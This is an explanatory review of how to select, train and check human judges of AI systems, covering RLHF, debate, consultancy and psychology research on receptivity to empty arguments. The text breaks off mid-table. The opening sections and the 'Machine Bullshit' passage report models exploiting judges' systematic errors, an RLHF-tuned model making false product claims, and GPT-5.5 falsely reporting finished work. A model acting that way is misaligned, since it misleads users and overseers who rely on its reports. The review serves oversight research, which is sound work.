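# Who is persuaded by fluent but empty arguments, and how to choose, train and check the human judges of AI systems

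## What oversight judges do, and what counts as an empty argument

An oversight judge is a person, or sometimes another AI model, whose verdicts developers use to train an AI system or to approve or reject its output. Many plans for supervising capable AI give this job to people with no expertise in the subject, who have to rely on the arguments the system offers.

The most familiar verdict is a preference rating, in which a judge reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically collect many such ratings, train a second model to predict them, and then adjust the main model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. This method rewards whatever judges like, regardless of their reasons. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgement at every stage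 as well as in ratings, from choosing training data to auditing systems and overseeing them in use.

People also approve work that AI has done. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI produces 75% or more of their new code. By Anthropic's count, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Anthropic uses "led" to mean that the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. Approval matters even more when the work concerns safety. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether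 the next model is safe. People would evaluate the results, including an estimate of the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

All of this gets harder once the system is better at the task than the judge. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a judge who cannot tell from reading a model's code whether it will run. Training then makes the problem worse because a model can earn reward from judges' systematic errors, which are errors they make predictably and in the same direction. If judges reliably prefer a confident tone, for example, the model can score well by sounding confident. Collecting enough ratings cancels out random misreadings, but it does not remove this preference. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that training concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers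 are least likely to catch, so approval does not show correctness.

Psychologists have documented many possible examples of such errors. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, list anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it, and context effects, in which an irrelevant third option changes a person's choice between two others. They argue that the same biases distort the feedback used to train production systems, though researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text. Bodkin and colleagues see the volume of AI output as the nearer danger, because it could overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for an expert to understand. A judge who has to find a subtle error in a hurry faces both problems.

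### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. Bodkin and colleagues recount how the term's meaning has shifted. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others used it for the problem of training AI systems well with limited human oversight, while Samuel Bowman and others used it in 2022 for the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. AISI summarises the common idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. Scalable oversight is still largely a research programme, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading laboratory uses such a protocol in production.

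In a debate, two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks, and the first has no answer. The judge only had to follow the exchange, without knowing anything about passport offices beforehand. If both debaters are skilled, each will have chosen its strongest argument, so one short exchange is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

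In consultancy, the comparison format, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use it to simulate the training signal that RLHF provides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. In most experiments the adviser's answer is right half the time, which is convenient because a judge who accepts every answer then scores exactly 50%. Users of a good commercial system meet wrong answers less often, and may check less as a result.

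### The assumption about people

Both formats depend on a non-expert being able to tell a good argument from a bad one. The hope for debate is that the true case will also be the most convincing, because an honest debater can expose a liar's mistakes. If judges still prefer the liar's case, training an AI on their verdicts teaches it to lie more convincingly.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned this assumption into an empirical question about people. They argued that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and faults. An honest debater can point out which facts are worth checking, which helps a judge who is capable of checking them. But a judge with strong confirmation bias, who readily accepts misleading evidence for what they already believe, will get more of that evidence. This suggested that debate helps judges find the truth if their ability is above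 some threshold and magnifies their faults if it is below. Irving and Askell did not know whether people are above the threshold. They also conceded that it was only an intuition, and that it might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fail on many of them.

AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed social science experiments with people as the debaters. Each experiment would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. If the debaters were chosen at random, honesty might win merely because most people lie badly, and a trained AI system might lie better. So the debaters have to be skilled before we can learn much about the judge from the result.

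Their trials were informal. In one debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who had been present throughout picked the lying expert as the honest one. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't realize this and so never corrected it. In a second debate the judge could interrupt with questions, and every judge, including several who read only the transcript, identified the honest side. Two debates prove little, but the first shows that an unnoticed misunderstanding can lead a judge to the wrong answer even without clever deception.

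Irving and Askell listed open questions that researchers still work from: how well untrained people judge, whether good judges can be told from bad ones, whether the skill carries from one subject to another, and what training or teamwork adds. Forecasting research had found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals and keep doing so for years. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way. They acknowledged that researchers can measure a judge only on questions with known answers, while oversight is meant to handle questions without them.

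### What makes an argument empty

The usual starting point is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, which describes bullshit as speech produced with indifference to how things are. A liar has to think he knows the truth in order to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter picks whatever words suit his purpose, whether or not they are true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy and still be wrong because of how it was made. He adds that people cannot avoid bullshit when they have to talk about things they do not understand, and a system built to answer every question will often be in that position.

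*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that Frankfurt's account of bullshit applies to software even if software can't be indifferent to anything, because the account describes a way of producing statements. Any process rewarded for sounding convincing, regardless of accuracy, fits it. The paper calls this "bullshit without bullshitter". *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a Bullshit Index as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability a model internally assigns to a statement and whether the model asserts it. A model scores near 0 if its claims follow its internal estimates, and also if it lies systematically, since its claims then follow those estimates in reverse. A model whose claims are unrelated to its estimates scores near 1, so the index separates bullshit from lying, as Frankfurt did.

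Liang and colleagues then looked at what happens when developers tune a small model for immediate user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, when Llama-3-8b had no information on whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the feature was there in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The index rose by about 0.29. After RLHF, the model's claims depended less on its internal estimates, though it was not much more confused about the products.

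Frankfurt's definition, however, is hard for a judge to apply because it depends on the speaker's state of mind, and the judge sees only text. Speakers who are indifferent to the truth can make sound arguments, sincere speakers can make worthless ones, and evasive speakers can dodge a question using only true statements. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) gives a more useful description, which is text that implies meaning or truth but does not adequately contain it. Similarly, an empty argument is text that reads as meaningful and well reasoned but gives no support for its conclusion. The conclusion may still be correct. A judge who rejects an empty argument for a true answer has judged the argument well, but the rejection will count as a mistake if the experiment scores only answers.

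### Four things a judge may face

Misleading text comes in several forms, and they demand different things of the reader.

Some text is meaningless. Pennycook and colleagues give the example "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which is a string of buzzwords in grammatical order. The same words in scrambled order would impress nobody, because only the grammar suggests that somebody meant something by them. To catch such a sentence, a reader has to ask what it would mean for it to be true and, if they can't find an answer, conclude that the problem is in the sentence rather than in their own understanding.

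Other text makes a sound argument but adds irrelevant technical material. One example is a correct explanation of why bridges have expansion joints, followed by an equation that plays no part in it. Judges may give credit for such material, and may do so even when the text contains no sound argument.

Fluent text can also be false. Careful reading may not help the judge notice, because the sentences mean something and the reasoning may be valid. The judge needs to know the relevant fact or hear it from an opponent. AI systems readily produce false text under pressure. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the work in 29% of samples.

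Finally, an argument may be too long or too tangled to check. AISI recalls human experiments at OpenAI, reported in 2020, in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. A flaw can also lie in how evidence is combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that a model is safe. If all ten share one unproven assumption, a reviewer who treats them as independent will be far too confident, even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. Judges can't simply reject every difficult argument, because a tangled argument may still be sound.

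Most psychological studies concern meaningless or decorated text, while most AI experiments concern fluent text that is false, so findings from one do not automatically apply to the other. Carro and colleagues had debaters defend true and false statements about topics such as the history of supersonic aircraft. A person who recognizes every mystical aphorism as meaningless could still lack the knowledge to tell which of those statements were false. Pennycook and colleagues warned that their material was one extreme type among many and that researchers should specify which type they use in later studies.

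The types also differ in how much harm they do. Liang and colleagues estimated how each form of misleading language affected the value of shoppers' choices after RLHF. Flowery but empty rhetoric had no significant effect, while paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, did the most damage. This result comes from a single simulated shop, and empty prose is a bigger risk for a judge of research than for a shopper choosing a television. Human raters in the same work also hardly agreed on which answers contained which form, with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) between 0.03 and 0.18.

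### Discrimination and response bias

A judge may accept empty arguments for two reasons. Pennycook and colleagues distinguish a readiness to find things true or meaningful, whatever their content, from a failure to notice that a particular statement is vague. The first is a response bias, a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting arguments. The second is a weakness in discrimination, the ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones, however lenient the judge is.

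Two hypothetical judges each read a mixture of sound and empty arguments. Judge A accepts 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the empty ones. Judge B accepts 50% of the sound ones and 14% of the empty ones. B is fooled about a third as often as A, so most people would hire B.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such problems, treats each argument as leaving the judge with an impression of soundness that is stronger or weaker from case to case. Sound arguments leave stronger impressions on average, and the judge accepts everything above a cutoff. Discrimination is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

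d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Hits are the share of sound arguments that judges accept, and false alarms are the share of empty arguments they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1).

| | Sound accepted | Empty accepted | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 40% | 0.842 − (−0.253) | about 1.10 |
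| Judge B | 50% | 14% | 0 − (−1.080) | about 1.08 |

The two are practically equal at telling sound from empty. B has a stricter cutoff and pays for it by throwing out half of the good arguments. If A became stricter, until only 14% of the empty arguments got through, the model predicts that A would accept about 51% of the sound ones and look just like B. (The calculation assumes that impressions of both kinds of argument follow normal curves of equal width, which real data only approximate.)

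Which judge is more useful depends on how many of the arguments are sound. If 90 of every 100 are sound, A judges 78 correctly and B about 54. If 90 are empty, A judges 62 correctly and B about 82. Instructions or incentives may be enough to move a judge's cutoff for accepting arguments, but poor discrimination between sound and empty arguments calls for a different judge, more training or a better format. Leniency matters more when the judge hears a single consultant and can accept everything than when the judge must choose between two debaters.

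To measure discrimination, a test must therefore include sound arguments as well as empty ones. A test with only empty statements gives a false-alarm rate, and a high rate may come from a person who cannot tell sound arguments from empty ones or from one who rates everything generously.

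## Which people are impressed by empty statements

The usual measure of how easily empty text impresses a person began as a test that contained only empty statements. Pennycook and colleagues took the statements from two websites that randomly arrange words into grammatical, mystical-sounding sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". One site takes its words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, the author of *Quantum Healing*, and the other from a list of New Age vocabulary.

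Participants read ten of these sentences and rated how profound each one was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). A person's average rating measures their bullshit receptivity, the standard research term for the tendency to rate meaningless but impressive statements as profound, true or astute. The instructions asked people to think about what each statement might mean and gave no hint that it might mean nothing. Pennycook and colleagues point out that people may assume a sentence in a psychology study has a point. An oversight judge who knows that some arguments will be bad should start out warier, so the raw ratings probably exaggerate how easily such a judge would be impressed by nonsense, and are less informative than the differences between people.

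In the first study, 279 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo in Canada rated the sentences 2.6 on average, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3, and only 18% gave one below 2.

### Reflection, vocabulary and belief

The students also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short word problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Shane Frederick introduced the original three problems in 2005. The best known asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Almost anyone can do the arithmetic, so the test mostly measures whether people check an answer that feels right. Pennycook and colleagues used a seven-problem version. They expected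 scores on it to predict receptivity to pseudo-profound sentences, because such a sentence also makes a good first impression, which lasts only if the reader doesn't ask what the sentence means.

Other tests covered numeracy, vocabulary (as a measure of verbal intelligence) and classic reasoning errors such as the gambler's fallacy. The students also rated whether sentences like "A rock lives for a long time" could be literally true. Psychologists call the tendency to rate such sentences as literally true "ontological confusion", because it mixes up categories such as living and lifeless things.

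| Measure in the first study | Correlation with bullshit receptivity | Random pairs that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | −.33 | 61% |
| Reasoning errors avoided | −.28 | 59% |
| Verbal intelligence | −.37 | 62% |
| Numeracy | −.13 | 54% |
| Ontological confusion | .31 | 60% |
| Religious belief | .27 | 59% |

The last column restates each correlation as a comparison between two people. If we pick two students at random, the one with the higher Cognitive Reflection score will be less impressed by nonsense about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. (If both scores follow normal curves, the share is ½ + arcsin|r|/π, where r is the correlation.) The share rises only to about 69% when one person outscores 84% of the population on the test and the other outscores 16%. Differences in reflection account for about 11% of the variance in receptivity to nonsense,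 so the test is useful for assessing groups but much less useful for assessing a particular candidate.

These correlations are weak partly because the tests are imprecise. The first study's numeracy test had three questions and a reliability of only .47, where 1 means no random error. In the second study, which used nine questions, the correlation with numeracy strengthened from −.13 to −.25. Correcting for random error in the first study's Cognitive Reflection and receptivity scores would strengthen their correlation from −.33 to roughly −.42. But anyone who gives people these tests has only their uncorrected scores.

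The second study repeated the exercise with 187 American adults from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Pennycook and colleagues added ten of Chopra's tweets, which they had picked for vagueness. People found the tweets slightly more profound than the random sentences (2.77 against 2.46), and the two sets of ratings correlated at .88, so the trait isn't an artefact of computer-generated text. Measured performance predicted receptivity better than people's descriptions of themselves did. Receptivity was higher among people who said they trusted their intuition (a correlation of .30), but how much people said they enjoyed thinking made no significant difference.

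### How much of the trait is leniency

A high receptivity score may mostly reflect response bias, since someone who finds nonsense profound may find everything profound. Pennycook and colleagues cite a 1949 demonstration in which Bertram Forer gave psychology students supposedly individual personality sketches. All the sketches contained the same 13 vague statements, taken from a newsstand astrology book, and every student accepted at least eight of them.

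To find out how much leniency mattered, Pennycook and colleagues mixed motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", in with the nonsense. Ratings of the two correlated at .38 among 114 people in the third study and .43 among 232 people in the fourth. Pfattheicher and Schindler found a correlation of .52 in *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio, Trump and Conservatism* (2016). The third study also included mundane sentences, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". Most people gave these the lowest rating, but 22 of the 114 found some depth in them. Those 22 also rated the nonsense as more profound and did worse on the reasoning test.

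Leniency is part of the trait but can't be all of it, because ratings of nonsense and ratings of quotations follow different patterns. In the third study, people who avoided reasoning errors gave lower ratings to nonsense (−.33) but not significantly lower ratings to quotations (−.12). The contrast is sharper in *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, a survey of over a thousand Swedes. People who saw meaning in nonsense were less likely to give to charity or volunteer, while people who saw meaning in truly profound statements were more likely to. If leniency were the whole explanation, both results would have gone in the same direction.

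To try to remove the effect of leniency, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating for nonsense from their average for quotations and called the difference "bullshit sensitivity". A person who gives quotations 4 and nonsense 3 gets the same score as one who gives them 2 and 1. Sensitivity correlated with avoiding reasoning errors at .23 in the third study but at only .10 in the fourth, which was not significant. Excluding everyone who knew who Chopra was raised the fourth study's correlation to .19. Belief in alternative medicine correlated with higher ratings of nonsense (.24) but not reliably with the difference score (−.08).

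Difference scores carry the random error of both scales. In the fourth study, the two scales had reliabilities of .89 and .80, which implies a reliability of about .75 for the difference. The subtraction also assumes that the quotations deserve high ratings, but Pfattheicher and Schindler used one of them, the sentence about the wet person and the rain, as an example of a mundane statement. A careful reader who agrees with them and rates it low gets a lower sensitivity score. Pennycook and colleagues accept that the measure needs control statements that match the nonsense more closely.

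A statistician can instead hold quotation ratings constant, which means comparing people who like the quotations equally. In the fourth study, this weakens the link between receptivity and avoiding reasoning errors only from −.21 to about −.17. The link with belief in alternative medicine falls from .24 to about .18, whereas subtraction had made it disappear. Subtraction removes that link because believers in alternative medicine rate both quotations and nonsense more highly, so the gap between their ratings is no smaller than other people's. The link remains when quotation ratings are held constant because believers rate nonsense higher than other people who like the quotations equally.

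The gap matters more for choosing judges, because a judge has to separate good arguments from bad ones. But neither method can replace d′. Calculating d′ requires people to accept or reject material whose quality is undisputed, and the quality of motivational quotations is open to dispute.

### Results across 46 experiments

Later studies have largely found the same pattern as the first ones. Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues, in *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, combined 46 experiments in 12 meta-analyses. People with more faith in intuition and stronger religious, paranormal or conspiracy beliefs were more receptive to empty statements. People who did well on tests of cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence and numerical ability were less receptive. Dolan (2025), in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound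 bullshit*, reports that the experiments involved more than 13,600 people and that cognitive reflection had the strongest negative link with receptivity. In Pennycook's first study, the link with verbal intelligence was slightly stronger than the link with cognitive reflection.

The review also strengthens the objection about leniency. Dolan calls the link between liking nonsense and liking motivational quotations one of the most robust findings, and Sepúlveda‐Páez and colleagues confirmed that liking nonsense is also linked to liking mundane statements.

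All 46 experiments used some version of the same scale, so their results are consistent about who is impressed by mystical sentences but don't show who is impressed by other kinds of empty text. Most of the data came from Canada and the United States. Critics also say that the Cognitive Reflection Test overlaps with numeracy, which is plausible because it consists of mathematical word problems. Combining more experiments reduces random error but doesn't remove these shared limits. There is less data from other countries. The Swedish survey fits the idea that ratings of nonsense and of real profundity differ, and in Slovakia people with better verbal ability were better at telling the two apart.

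Researchers have also looked for the habits of mind behind these correlations. PsyPost (2023) mentions earlier work that linked receptivity to empty statements with illusory pattern perception, which means seeing order in random arrangements, and with a tendency to claim knowledge one doesn't have. The link with pattern perception makes sense, since a reader who finds meaning in a random string of words has found a pattern that isn't there.

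Pennycook and colleagues distinguish reflexive open-mindedness, in which people accept ideas with little processing, from reflective open-mindedness, in which they look for information in order to criticise ideas. They expected the first to raise receptivity to empty statements and the second to lower it. The usual advice to choose "open-minded" judges therefore needs a qualification, because the word covers both kinds.

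The correlations with religion and politics have received more attention than their size justifies. Religious belief correlated with receptivity at .27 in both of the first two studies. The nonsense statements use vocabulary from spiritual writing, so familiarity with such language may explain part of this. Among American adults, receptivity correlates with social conservatism at .29 and with economic conservatism at .14. Even at .29, the more socially conservative of two randomly chosen people is also the more receptive about 59% of the time, so neither religion nor politics is a sensible basis for judging an individual.

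### Scientific nonsense

Oversight judges are much more likely to read bad technical prose than bad mysticism. Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020), in *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, made a scale to measure receptivity to such prose by replacing the central words in real laws of physics with random entries from a physics glossary. One of the resulting statements includes the phrase "total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". In three online studies, 1,948 Americans rated how truthful these statements were from 1 to 5. Participants in the first two studies also rated ten real laws.

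Participants rated the real laws only slightly higher than the nonsense, with averages of 3.01 and 2.75. Those who rated the nonsense highly usually rated the real physics highly too. The correlation was .62, higher than any of those for mystical sentences and quotations. Evans and colleagues concede that the real laws may have been too difficult for their participants. Readers who cannot follow either kind of statement have little basis for rating them except a general trust in scientific language, and non-expert judges will often be in that position.

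Evans and colleagues checked for one simple form of leniency, the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes. They measured how readily people agreed with opposite descriptions of their own personality, and accounting for this hardly changed the other results. But a person can answer personality questions carefully and still trust any statement that contains a scientific word like "photon", so the check doesn't answer most of the objection.

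People who believed more strongly in the value of science gave higher ratings to both the nonsense (.12) and the real laws (.15), and were very slightly better at telling them apart (.07). All three effects are tiny, but they suggest that respect for science raises people's ratings of anything that sounds scientific much more than it improves their judgement. Social conservatives also rated the nonsense higher (.18), even though they tended to believe less in science.

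In the third study, 1,040 people took a scientific literacy test of seven true-or-false questions, such as whether the centre of the Earth is very hot. Their scores had no reliable relationship with their ratings of scientific nonsense, but the link between receptivity to mystical nonsense and receptivity to scientific nonsense was weaker among people with higher scores. For a person one standard deviation below average in literacy, a one-point rise in standardised receptivity to mystical nonsense predicted a rise of about 0.66 in receptivity to scientific nonsense, compared with 0.54 for a person one standard deviation above average.

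This is weak evidence about experts. Knowing that the centre of the Earth is hot doesn't help anyone judge a statement about stiff photons, and a physicist would presumably have rejected most of the list. The practical lesson is that people with a good general education may feel comfortable with a technical subject without knowing enough to notice that a sentence about it is meaningless.

### Corporate jargon

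Shane Littrell, a psychologist at Cornell University, published a scale in 2026 that measures how impressed people are by empty office language. He took quotations from executives at large companies, kept their grammatical structure, and filled in random buzzwords (QOSHE, *New Research*, 2026). Across four studies, 1,018 working adults from the United States and Canada rated how much "business savvy" the invented statements and real ones from executives showed, without knowing which were real. In the second study, about 26% saw a good amount or a great deal of business savvy in the invented statements.

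According to Chuniversiteit's *Corporate bullshit considered harmful*, six of the 20 statements in the first study did not separate cleanly into nonsense and real speech, and Littrell excluded them. Results for the other 14 suggested that a taste for corporate nonsense is distinct from a taste for corporate speech in general, although people who liked one also tended to like the other. Excluding the six must have made the two tastes look more distinct than they are in an office. A statement from a real executive may also be just as empty as a random one, so a test of judgement that treats every real statement as sound is a poor one.

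As in earlier research, the workers least impressed by the nonsense did better on tests of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and actively open-minded thinking, which is close to what Pennycook and colleagues meant by reflective openness. Insurance Business, in *Does your bullsh\*t receptivity mean that you might be dumb?*, quotes Littrell as saying that these workers are "specifically less impressed by corporate bullshit" and no less receptive to corporate speech overall.

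Littrell then gave participants a situational judgement test, which presents workplace problems and scores the quality of people's decisions. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) reports in *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership* that receptivity to corporate bullshit was the strongest predictor of poor decisions, ahead of variables such as job satisfaction and trust in one's supervisor. The result held in a fourth study, whose participants were somewhat better educated and worked in fields such as finance and human resources.

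Of these studies, this one comes closest to the work of an oversight judge, because it measures a series of decisions with better and worse answers. But the result is a correlation, and weaker reasoning could make people both like jargon and choose badly. Price suggests in *Don't Work Where Bullshit Is the Job* that the workers who liked jargon may be doing rather well in many companies, since they were also more satisfied, trusted their managers more and found mission statements more inspiring. Littrell did not measure careers or job performance, and wants to compare the scores with sales figures and supervisors' ratings next. Price's point matters less for oversight, because a judge's job is to get the answer right, even if liking jargon helps people get ahead in a company.

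### Whether resistance carries over

Littrell imagines a business professional who laughs at New Age talk of vibrational energies but is taken in at work the next day by a "customer differentiated value proposition". How common are such people?

Evans and colleagues provide the best estimate, since they had the same people rate both mystical and scientific nonsense. They found a correlation of .60, though they had expected none or a negative one. An earlier study by Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues had found about the same correlation between ratings of mystical nonsense and of empty statements on health, relationships, economics and politics. At .60, about 70% of the people who are less impressed than average by mystical nonsense are also less impressed than average by the scientific kind. The other 30% are like Littrell's imaginary professional.

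The .60 correlation between ratings of the two kinds of nonsense partly reflects leniency, because people who are generous on one five-point scale tend to be generous on the next. Holding ratings of the real physical laws constant lowers the correlation to roughly .5. That is still substantial, so some people do seem to have a general weakness for empty statements. But this weakness doesn't fully explain the ratings, because Evans and colleagues found that a statistical model with two related underlying traits fitted the data much better than a model with one.

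Experiments that try to change people's receptivity also suggest that it has more than one cause. *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes three studies in which participants thought critically about their reasons for their beliefs and how they would explain them to others. This made them less receptive to mystical nonsense but had no effect on their receptivity to scientific nonsense or fake news. If a single weakness lay behind all three, the exercise should have helped at least a little with each.

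In Littrell's data, the corporate scale, which uses the language of the workplace, predicted workplace decisions better than Pennycook's mystical one did. A low score on the mystical scale is a mildly encouraging sign in a candidate judge of technical arguments, but that person may still give too much credit to equations or machine-learning vocabulary.

### Whether poor detectors know it

Littrell and his colleague Jonathan Fugelsang had reasons to doubt that easily impressed people know they are. One reason, quoted in PsyPost, is that a con man might think nobody can con him because he "knows all the tricks". The two researchers tested how confident people who fall for nonsense are in their ability to detect it, and the article about their work describes a "blind spot".

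In two Slovak studies, with 596 and 433 adults, Čavojová, Jakub Šrol and Ivan Brezina asked participants to label a mixture of nonsense and motivational sayings as "profound" or "not profound", then estimate how well they and other people had done. Dolan (2025), in *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits*, reports that the participants who were worst at spotting nonsense overestimated their scores and tended to think they had done better than others, while the best underestimated their scores. People with higher self-esteem gave themselves higher estimates but were no better at the task.

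Part of this pattern is a statistical necessity. Anyone with a very low score has more room to guess too high than too low, and the reverse is true at the top. If people guessed their scores at random, the worst would still overestimate on average and the best would still underestimate. The studies therefore don't prove that poor detectors are especially bad at judging their own ability. But a judge's own estimate is still a poor way to find out how good the judge is.

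The overconfidence may extend beyond nonsense. In a study of problem solving that PsyPost covered in 2023, people with high receptivity did as well as others on verbal analogies and a memory task but tended to overestimate their results. An oversight judge with this tendency is poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence doesn't match their accuracy. This can do harm even when their answers are no worse than other people's.

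Cynicism is no better than confidence as a sign that someone can detect bullshit. Littrell's participants who reported the most bullshit in their own workplaces were no better at recognising it, and they admitted to producing more of it. In the Slovak studies, people who often used empty talk to persuade others were, on the whole, worse at detecting it. The exception was people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate others. They said they bullshitted more and were also better at spotting it.

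## Which features of a text make an empty argument persuasive

Some features of a text raise its ratings among readers in general, including those who would dismiss a mystical aphorism. Researchers usually test such a feature by adding it to a text without changing the argument, so any rise in ratings must come from the addition. They have tested brain science, technical terms, equations, lively delivery and prestigious sources, and the sizes of the effects vary considerably.

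### Irrelevant neuroscience

In experiments that Deena Weisberg and others published in 2008, people read about a psychological finding and then rated an explanation of it from −3 to +3. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, which is called the "curse of knowledge". The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who knows less. The bad explanation only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added that brain scans linked the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe, which sounds like a cause but doesn't explain why knowing a fact would distort anyone's estimate.

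Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Novices, students and experts all preferred the good explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among the 81 novices and the 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course. The 48 neuroscience experts were not impressed by the irrelevant neuroscience, and they rated good explanations lower when it was included.

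The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, and readers may like length. To separate the two effects, *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested long and short explanations, with and without neuroscience. Neuroscience raised the average rating from 0.11 to 0.34, and extra length raised it from 0.12 to 0.34, although the extra words added nothing of value. The two effects were independent. Good explanations were rated 0.71 higher than bad ones on average, but that gap would shrink to about 0.26 if only the bad explanation were long and mentioned neuroscience.

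In a second experiment, 255 people compared a good and a bad explanation directly, much as a judge compares two debaters. They generally picked the good one, except when the bad one contained neuroscience and the good one didn't. In a third experiment, plain references to the brain worked as well as technical terms. Pictures of brains probably add nothing. An early study attributed the whole effect to them, but Weisberg and colleagues list several later studies that failed to replicate that result.

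Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants. On average, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen rating with neuroscience would be higher than one without it about 57% of the time. Bennett and McLaughlin found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be smaller. The results also varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a drop of 0.22 standard deviations to a gain of 0.72. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they rated how convincing a text was or gave a jury's verdict. Irrelevant neuroscience may therefore sway judges who approve or reject work less than judges who give preference ratings, which are closer to satisfaction.

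Claims about other sciences have held up less well. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* concluded that readers also favour explanations that include irrelevant material from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce this in three preregistered online experiments, even though some of their materials were identical to the originals. They suggest that the effect is weaker than people thought and may be changing over time.

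Väth and colleagues ran a replication with 430 people at six levels of expertise, from no high school diploma to university staff in neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience increased an explanation's persuasiveness most among people with the least expertise. If the six levels are evenly spaced, as the statistical model assumes, adding a sentence about the brain made an explanation as much more persuasive to people with only a high school diploma as replacing a restatement with a real explanation did. The effect disappears at about the level of a science degree, and neuroscientists found explanations less persuasive with the added sentence.

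The same neuroscientists showed no clear advantage in telling good explanations from bad ones, and some of them rated mere restatements 2 or 3. Experts did much better in Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor's *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), which recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. On average, they rated good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, compared with 0.89 and 0.20 across all participants in the replication. Experts who ignore irrelevant detail may still miss that a text contains no argument, so a screening test has to check for both abilities.

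### Jargon in place of a missing step

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people on why readers would give credit for a term they don't understand. One text explained why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The circular version was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". One version added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves, and another used the jargon in place of the plain words. Complete explanations described each step, from the static electricity that crushing produces to the light that the sugar gives off, and minimal explanations were between the circular and complete ones in detail.

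| Explanation | Satisfaction without jargon | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replaces plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replaces plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
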